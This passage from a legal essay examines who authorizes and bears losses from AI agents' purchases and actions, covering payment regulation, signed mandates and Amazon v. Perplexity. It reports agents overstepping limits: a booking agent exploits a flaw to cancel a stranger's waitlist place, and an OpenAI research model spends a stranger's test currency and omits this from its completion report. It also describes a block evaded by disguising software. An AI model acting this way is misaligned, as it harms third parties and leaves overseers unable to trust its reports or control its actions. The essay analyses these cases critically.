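It is harder to apply this to an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. If Fowler's saved card had been a debit card, there would have been at least three ways to describe the egg purchase:

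| Who initiated the transfer | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer, using the agent as a tool | The customer, since no other person was involved |
| The company that runs the agent, to which she gave access | The customer, because of the exclusion |
| The company, but signing in to a grocery account did not give it her card | The bank, above her $50 or $500, if she received no benefit |

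A customer would have to argue for the last description, and Fowler could truthfully have said he had forgotten about the cards. But the phrase "other means of access" is broad, and the commentary includes no test of what the customer had in mind when she gave that access. Eating the eggs would also weaken her claim.

Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is on whether the customer or the bank pays. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers the question largely settled. A customer who gives her card or login details to another person or a program must bear the consequences, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank has broken its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from that answer, still treats as open whether connecting an agent counts as providing an access device, and asks what happens when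 an outsider takes control of the agent. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, notes that banks are also liable for "incorrect" transfers, and asks whether they may end up paying for agents' mistakes. That seems unlikely when the bank has sent exactly the amount the shop requested. Goodwin is probably right that the customer pays for an ordinary mistake like the eggs.

The exclusion depends on whether the customer gave the agent access, not on whether she permitted the purchase. The commentary assumes that she did not permit it, since it deals with people who exceed their authority. A bank's refusal to refund her therefore doesn't show that the agent had permission, just as apparent authority can bind a principal to a deal she forbade. Under the rule, she should also tell her bank if she wants to end the agent's access, because telling only the agent to stop buying things doesn't protect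 her if it continues.

### Credit cards and the contract with the shop

Fowler paid by credit card, so a different rule, Regulation Z, applied. It limits a customer's loss from unauthorized use to $50, but a purchase counts as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls the matter "at best, unclear". A credit card customer can also dispute a purchase of goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

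If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss. In Fowler's case, that would be harsh on the grocer, who delivered exactly the eggs that Operator ordered. Shops are also poorly prepared for these disputes. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that their fraud checks look for stolen cards and hijacked accounts. Here the account, the card and the agent are all genuine, and the customer's complaint is that the agent went too far. Some customers will also blame the agent to get out of purchases they merely regret.

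Whether the customer has a contract with the shop is a separate question. Most American states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to initiate an action without an individual's review, which seems to describe Operator fairly well.

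So Fowler could not have escaped the contract just because he was away from his computer when Operator clicked "buy". His better argument is that he never told Operator to buy anything. Section 14 does not say that a program has its user's permission for every contract it enters. This was easy to overlook when programs mostly placed orders that somebody had specified, but an AI agent may have to work out from an ordinary sentence whether its user wants to order at all.

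The customer can also make a claim against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin thinks most of the legal risk lies in these claims, because the statutes don't cover them and the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Fowler's case would have been strong, since OpenAI admitted the mistake. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a California law in force since January 2026 also bars companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. But hardly anyone would sue over $31. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association conference doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, partly because terms of service often rule out class actions. A company could therefore cause thousands of losses like Fowler's and compensate few of them.

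### What regulators said in 2026

In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a customer's explicit consent to a payment. Payment Expert (2026) describes this as a rule for people making deliberate decisions, and says the provisions on standing payment authorities only partly address payments by AI agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, listed agentic payments among its policy questions for the first time, but did not change any rules.

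HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, held a consultation from July to October 6 on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The Treasury acknowledged that the payment rules were not written with autonomous AI systems in mind, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm.

Pinsent Masons' *'High' priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised a more basic problem in a speech that month. A human agent who exceeds his remit becomes responsible for what he does, but software has no legal personality. Bailey asked whether the principal is then responsible at all times, with the AI agent as merely a tool. If so, no one would need to find the limits of the agent's authority to decide who pays, but consumers would bear the cost of faults that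 only the developer can fix.

Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says that the current British rules require working out whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who is liable. Regulation E largely avoids that difficult question, at the customer's expense.

American regulators have said less. In January the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal agencies had issued no specific guidance on AI agents in consumer payments, and it expected no quick change. In November Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells tools for handling card disputes, still found no CFPB rule or guidance on these agents.

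### A signed order for running shoes

Payment companies are trying to avoid these disputes by recording what the user authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses a record called a *mandate*, which the user signs digitally so that others can check that it came from her and that nobody has altered it. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. The system that OpenAI launched with the payment company Stripe uses payment tokens, codes that stand in for a card and work only for a specific merchant and amount, according to VentureBeat.

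A mandate would have helped Fowler a great deal. If Instacart had required a signed permission to buy before accepting an agent's order, his request to find cheap eggs would not have been enough, and Operator would have had to ask him for permission.

Now suppose a user does want to buy something and signs a mandate that says "running shoes, under $120, this week". This is what the mandate settles and what it leaves to the agent:

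| | What the mandate says | What the agent must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Running shoes | Size, width, brand, color, new or used |
| Price | Under $120 | Whether that includes tax and delivery, and whether cheaper is better |
| Time | This week | Whether the shoes must arrive this week or only be ordered |
| Seller | Nothing | Any shop, including one she has never heard of |
| Terms | Nothing | Returns, memberships, data sharing |
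| Payment method | Nothing | Card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency |

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may use new payment systems that lack the protections of card networks. An agent that saves its user $3 this way may also give up the user's right to dispute the purchase.

An agent buying shoes looks up the user's last shoe order, finds size 8 and buys that. She wears size 9, and the earlier pair was a present for her sister. The signature is valid and the price and date are fine, but she says she never authorized shoes she can't wear. Goodwin gives a similar example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The booking matches every stated preference, but the passenger can argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

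Under the test for implied authority, the user's case depends on whether the agent could reasonably believe that she wears size 8. Perhaps it could if the earlier order went to her own address without a gift note. If that order went to her sister, a careful shopper would have asked. The evidence for this is in her order history, not in the mandate. The records would settle a simpler dispute, in which the agent ordered size 9 and the shop sent size 8.

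**The subscription.** A shop sells the shoes for $115, or for $99 with a membership that is free for a month and then costs $15 a month. The agent takes the membership and spends less than $120. This is overreach, because the mandate was for shoes this week and the membership, which she never mentioned, would cost her $165 in its first year.

Software can catch the mistake only if it enforces the right limit. If it merely stops spending at $120 in total, the first renewal goes through, because $99 plus $15 is $114. If the permission to pay also expires at the end of the week, the renewal fails. Neither limit helps if the agent has typed her actual card number into the shop's form. (Operator, to its credit, declined an Instacart membership.)

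The agent finds shoes for $118 that the user can return and the same pair on final sale for $89. If the cheaper pair fits, she saves $29, and if it doesn't, she loses $89. On average, the cheaper pair is the better deal if the chance of a good fit is above about 75%, so an agent that is 90% sure of her size could defend buying it as what she would probably want.

But she hasn't decided to give up her right to return the shoes. Only the agent saw the words "final sale", and Frankfurt Kurnit says it is unsettled whether a consumer has received notice of terms that only her agent read. Goodwin asks whether a provider may assume authorization when the most important conditions are met, or must have the user review the terms before each purchase. Requiring review would be safer but would make the product less attractive. A reasonable default would be for the agent to buy only returnable goods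 unless the user has said otherwise. This would take none of her attention and would avoid the one mistake she couldn't correct.

### Whether a signature ends the dispute

A mandate is very good evidence against some claims. If the user says that she never asked for shoes, that someone changed her limit or that the agent spent $140, anyone can check. That is an improvement, because many disputes over human agents depend on two people's memories of a phone call.

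The three disputes over the shoes are different because both sides agree on what she signed but disagree about what it covers. FBT Gibbons describes an office manager who tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can show that the agent followed its substitution rule and stayed below its spending limit, but not that "reorder the usual toner" covered the substitute, the new seller or the delivery charge.

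A signature may even give a false impression of precision, because the agent will often write the mandate from what the user said. If she writes "I need something like my old running shoes" and the agent drafts "running shoes, under $120, this week", she may sign without noticing that the draft doesn't mention her old shoes.

More detailed mandates would reduce disputes. Goodwin advises providers to specify the type of transaction, the amounts, the merchants and the timing, and to state how much discretion the agent has over everything else. A shoe form with fields for size and returns would have prevented two of the three disputes. But nobody can list every condition, and an agent may save little effort for a user who has to fill in twenty fields.

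The provider should usually pay for a gap that it could easily have foreseen. It designs the form and sees thousands of orders, so it knows much better than any one user that an order for shoes needs a size. If the form has a field for size and the user enters the wrong one, the mistake is the user's. Making providers pay for these gaps would also give them a reason to ask about the conditions that cause the most disputes. They lack that reason while customers and shops bear the small losses.

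Alternatively, the user can sign the finished order rather than the instruction. If she reads and approves a cart marked "size 9, blue, $89, no returns, no membership", there is very little left to dispute. But the agent has to stop and ask her for that signature.

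## When the permission is not the user's to give

If Operator had stopped at the checkout, Fowler could have approved the egg purchase, because the money was his. But an agent can also affect things that belong to other people, such as a stranger's booking or a company's computers. In those cases, even the user's explicit approval may not be enough.

### A stranger's place on the waiting list

In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, asked an agent to get him a place in a pilates class that was often overbooked. The agent was built with OpenClaw, the software involved in Summer Yue's inbox accident, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bird had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report.

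The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that it had cancelled the first person's place as a test, and that he was now third. He told it to undo this, but the flaw only let it cancel other people's places, not restore them. The person it had removed would have to rejoin at the back.

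Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the software company and approved the draft with "Yeah, send it", according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which cites a report by ABC, the Australian broadcaster. Nobody seems to have told the person who lost their place.

Nearly all of this comes from Bird's account and the agent's messages to him. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," he wrote in a blog post he has since deleted. He declined to talk to the BBC, the software company would not discuss security with the ABC, and Anthropic didn't respond.

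### Did he authorize the removal?

Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Bird had explicitly asked the agent to move him to first place when the software had no legitimate feature for that. On this view, Bird more or less invited the removal. Bird also already knew that the agent had got around the gym's booking rules, and none of the accounts mention that he objected before he asked for more, which supports Roth's view. Similarly, in *Hogan*, the church's tolerance of earlier helpers was strong evidence that the painter could hire another.

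Still, a user who tolerates an agent booking an unclaimed place too early has not shown that he would accept it cancelling someone else's reservation. Bird had also asked whether something was possible, and a reasonable agent could have answered "no", or offered to watch for cancellations. As Graham Barlow writes in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, people know that a request to get into a class does not mean removing someone else from the list.

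The accounts differ on the order of events, which matters a lot for Roth's argument. The Next Web reports that the agent removed the other member before Bird asked about moving up, while The Indian Express (2026) reports that it did so afterward. If The Next Web is right, Bird's question cannot have authorized the removal, and the agent had only his request to book classes to go on.

Either way, the removal was probably overreach. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, notes that Bird did not explicitly approve it. ASD (2026) treats the incident as *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves the stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent.

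Calling the removal a test does little to excuse the agent. It cancelled a real person's reservation and seemingly found out only afterwards that it could not undo the cancellation. It could have left the list alone and told Bird that it suspected a flaw.

### Could he have authorized it?

Even an express instruction from Bird to "cancel whoever is first" would not have given the agent the authority to do so. An agent's authority comes from its principal, and a principal cannot pass on a power he doesn't have. The place belonged to the other member, who could have given it up, and the gym could have withdrawn it under its own rules.

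| What the agent did | Did Bird permit it? | Whose permission did it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Booked classes | Yes | Bird's, within the gym's rules |
| Booked them months early | Unclear, though he learned of it | The gym's as well |
| Removed another member | He says he never meant to | The member's or the gym's |
| Reported the flaw | Yes, after reading the draft | Bird's |

The distinction limits what a permission prompt can achieve. ASD advises people to review and approve their agents' actions, particularly when those actions may involve other users. A prompt would probably have prevented this removal, since Bird says he didn't want to cancel anyone's place. A more ruthless user would have approved it, but that approval could not replace the consent of the person losing the place.

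Barlow now ends his own requests to agents with a line telling them to use only an ordinary user's options. It also forbids them to exploit vulnerabilities, alter another person's booking or take any irreversible action "without asking me first". An agent could read those last words as applying to the whole list, and so alter a stranger's booking if Barlow agreed. Splitting the line in two would be safer. Barlow can approve an irreversible action that affects only himself, but the agent should refuse to change a stranger's booking even if he asks.

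It is unsettled who would have to compensate the removed member. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that it could be the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable booking system. It depends on what the user authorized, which risks were foreseeable and whether the conduct was in trade or commerce. So if Bird had ordered the removal, the agent would still have had no right to cancel the member's place, but it would have been easier to hold Bird responsible.

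### Money that looked abandoned

In autumn 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had spent a stranger's funds. On June 26 an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a training task that required it to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and install programs on Sepolia, a practice network for Ethereum. Sepolia charges users a fee in test currency, which has no market value. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not given the model a wallet containing test currency, or permission to spend from one it found.

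The model first tried to get free test currency, as developers commonly do, but failed. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the model then paid the fee from someone else's wallet. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, in which it questioned whether this was ethical. It settled the doubt by deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the currency "valueless".

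OpenAI concluded that a model may decide for itself that an action will do little damage and go ahead without the owner's consent, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

The model's reasoning was poor even on its own terms. A wallet that is easy to get into is not necessarily abandoned, since a developer who plans to use test currency might still protect it badly because so little is at stake. Nobody has identified the owner, so we don't know whether this wallet was abandoned. The currency had no market price, but the model had just failed to get any and could not finish without it, so it was worth something to anyone in the same position, which may well have included the owner.

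Even so, the harm was probably tiny. Tiny harm can excuse an agent from asking its own user, but the wallet's owner had not asked the model to do anything and had no part in deciding that the loss was too small to matter. The owner could fairly resent that, like the colleague in Pallikkathayil's example.

Free Press Journal relays the point that the same steps on Ethereum's main network would have taken real money. That is true, but the model might not have taken those steps there, because it relied partly on the currency's lack of value. The incident does show that the owner's only protection was the model's estimate of what the currency was worth.

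OpenAI could not have authorized the payment either. If OpenAI, as the model's principal, had told it to use any wallet it could find, the model would still have lacked permission from the stranger whose funds it spent.

The model reported that it had finished the task and did not mention where the money came from. Engadget writes that the model hid what it had done, though an omission doesn't prove it meant to deceive. OpenAI learned of the payment only three months later, on September 25, after expanding its monitoring. Bird's agent at least told him immediately what it had done, so he could try to reverse the removal and report the flaw. OpenAI says it has since added restrictions on internet access and an alert to security staff if a model gets online. These measures don't depend on a model's judgment about who owns what.

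### A shopper's agent and a shop that objects

The gym member and the owner of the wallet each lost something that was clearly theirs. It is less clear whose permission counts when a user has an agent use her own account on a website whose owner does not want agents there. American courts considered this question in 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent, the Assistant, can shop in the user's Amazon account. The Assistant did not identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent. Amazon withdrew its permission and at first blocked the Assistant, but Perplexity allegedly disguised it to get past the block. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s Digest, describes the dispute and argues that Perplexity should win this part of it.

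Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization a crime and grounds for a lawsuit. Amazon argued that customers can let Perplexity use their accounts, but only Amazon can let it use Amazon's servers. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, supported this argument. Power Ventures, a rival social network, had collected data from Facebook with the users' consent. The court held that once Facebook had revoked the company's access, the company needed permission from both Facebook and the users.

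Perplexity replied that the shopper herself visits Amazon, and that the Assistant is a tool, like Safari when it fills in her address and payment details at checkout.

The district court agreed with Amazon and on March 9 ordered Perplexity to stop using the Assistant for Amazon shopping. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated that order. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, because the Assistant works through the browser on the user's own machine. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions to the Assistant, but it does not communicate with Amazon's servers directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make shoppers criminally liable for helping with the access.

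The August ruling did not finally decide the lawsuit, since the appeal concerned an injunction. The Ninth Circuit didn't say whether the shopper's permission would have been enough if Perplexity had accessed the servers. It left *Power Ventures* standing and expressly reserved the question of whether a company's control over its agent could count as access on different facts. Many agents now run on their developer's computers, like the browser in ChatGPT Work, so the law could treat two agents differently depending on where each one runs, even if a shopper gives them the same instruction for the same account.

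### The case for presuming authorization

Wu wants courts to presume, wherever the software runs, that an agent carrying out its user's task shares her right to enter the account, as does the company behind the agent. The presumption would cover only the task she delegated and the steps necessary or incidental to it. The website could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular access served the company's own ends, such as collecting prices for its own business through the user's session.

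Wu builds on legal scholar Orin Kerr's 2016 work on the norms of computer trespass. Kerr argued that a website that gives someone an account also gives rights to that person's agents. Someone with the account holder's password has narrower rights and may enter only while acting as the account holder's agent. So if a woman gives her brother her password to pay a bill, he may log in and pay it, but he is trespassing if he logs in again the next week to see what she has been buying.

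*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) also supports Wu's rule. A police sergeant who was allowed to search a licence plate database ran a search in return for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the policy restricted the purpose of his searches, not his access to the database. Wu considers Amazon's objection similar, since Amazon lets the shopper in and objects only to the software she uses. Wu adds that people need fair notice of what counts as a crime, and that a shopper cannot be expected to know which computer her agent runs on.

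The best contrary view starts from *Power Ventures* and treats the AI company as a separate visitor. A shop that welcomes a customer may still turn away a friend she sends with her shopping list and purse. *Van Buren* doesn't quite answer this, because the sergeant had his own permission to use the database, while Amazon had withdrawn Perplexity's. The Supreme Court also left open which kinds of limits count as closing off access to a computer system. Amazon used a technical block as well as its terms of service, and a company that has to disguise its software to get in presumably understands that it is unwelcome. Wu responds that the block was aimed at the software and left the customer's login valid.

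The presumption is also hard for a website to rebut, because the website never sees what the user asked for. Wu acknowledges this and points out that the website can study the agent's traffic on its own servers and get the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. But the website may then have to sue before it can find out whether it has a case.

Wu's rule seems right for an anti-hacking law, because a shopper shouldn't risk prosecution over her choice of browser. But Wu accepts that Amazon can still block automated traffic, sue for breach of contract and close the accounts of customers who send agents against its terms. Amazon has apparently closed no such accounts, and it runs its own agent that buys from other retailers' sites, but the customer still risks having her account closed. An assistant that knows a shop forbids agents should tell her so before it shops there,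 because she may not want to risk an account with years of orders in it.

Wu's rule gives a sensible answer in the gym case, although the American statute would not govern a case in Melbourne. The agent was acting for Bird, so it would have the same rights as Bird, who had no right to cancel another member's place. A court that looked only at the technical barriers might wrongly conclude that the cancellation was permitted, because the software did not stop it.

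### What the user controls

An agent may presume what its user would permit, but that presumption reaches only what she controls. The Lisbon user controls some of her trip fully and some of it only in part:

| Possible step | Who controls it | What her permission settles |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling her own hotel room | She does, under the hotel's terms | Everything |
| Missing a meeting that a colleague called | She controls her own attendance | That she won't be there |
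| Cancelling that colleague's meeting | The colleague | Nothing |
| Paying with her employer's card | The employer | Only what the employer lets her spend |
| Booking on a site that forbids agents | She controls her account, the company its site | The use of her account |

An agent that is 99% sure she wants the meeting cancelled still has to work out whose meeting it is before her wishes become relevant. Her calendar may let her assistant delete the meeting for everyone, but that doesn't make it hers to cancel. Bird's agent was able to cancel a stranger's place because the gym's software was missing a check.

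An agent often can't tell who controls something, such as a folder that several people use. Asking the user helps, because she may know that the folder is hers or that her team has agreed to clear it out. The agent can usually rely on her answer if she is in a position to know. But "yes, delete it" tells the agent little about whose files they are, so an agent that asks only for approval will not find out that they belong to someone else.

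Owners also give permission in advance. People who hand out free test currency have agreed that strangers may take it, so the OpenAI model was right to try those sources first. The gym likewise offers any open place to the next person on its waiting list. When such offers run out, the agent can ask the owner or tell its user that it could not finish. The railway that stabled an unclaimed horse acted without the owner's permission, but it did so to look after the owner's property, whereas Bird's agent and the OpenAI model used other people's property for their own tasks.
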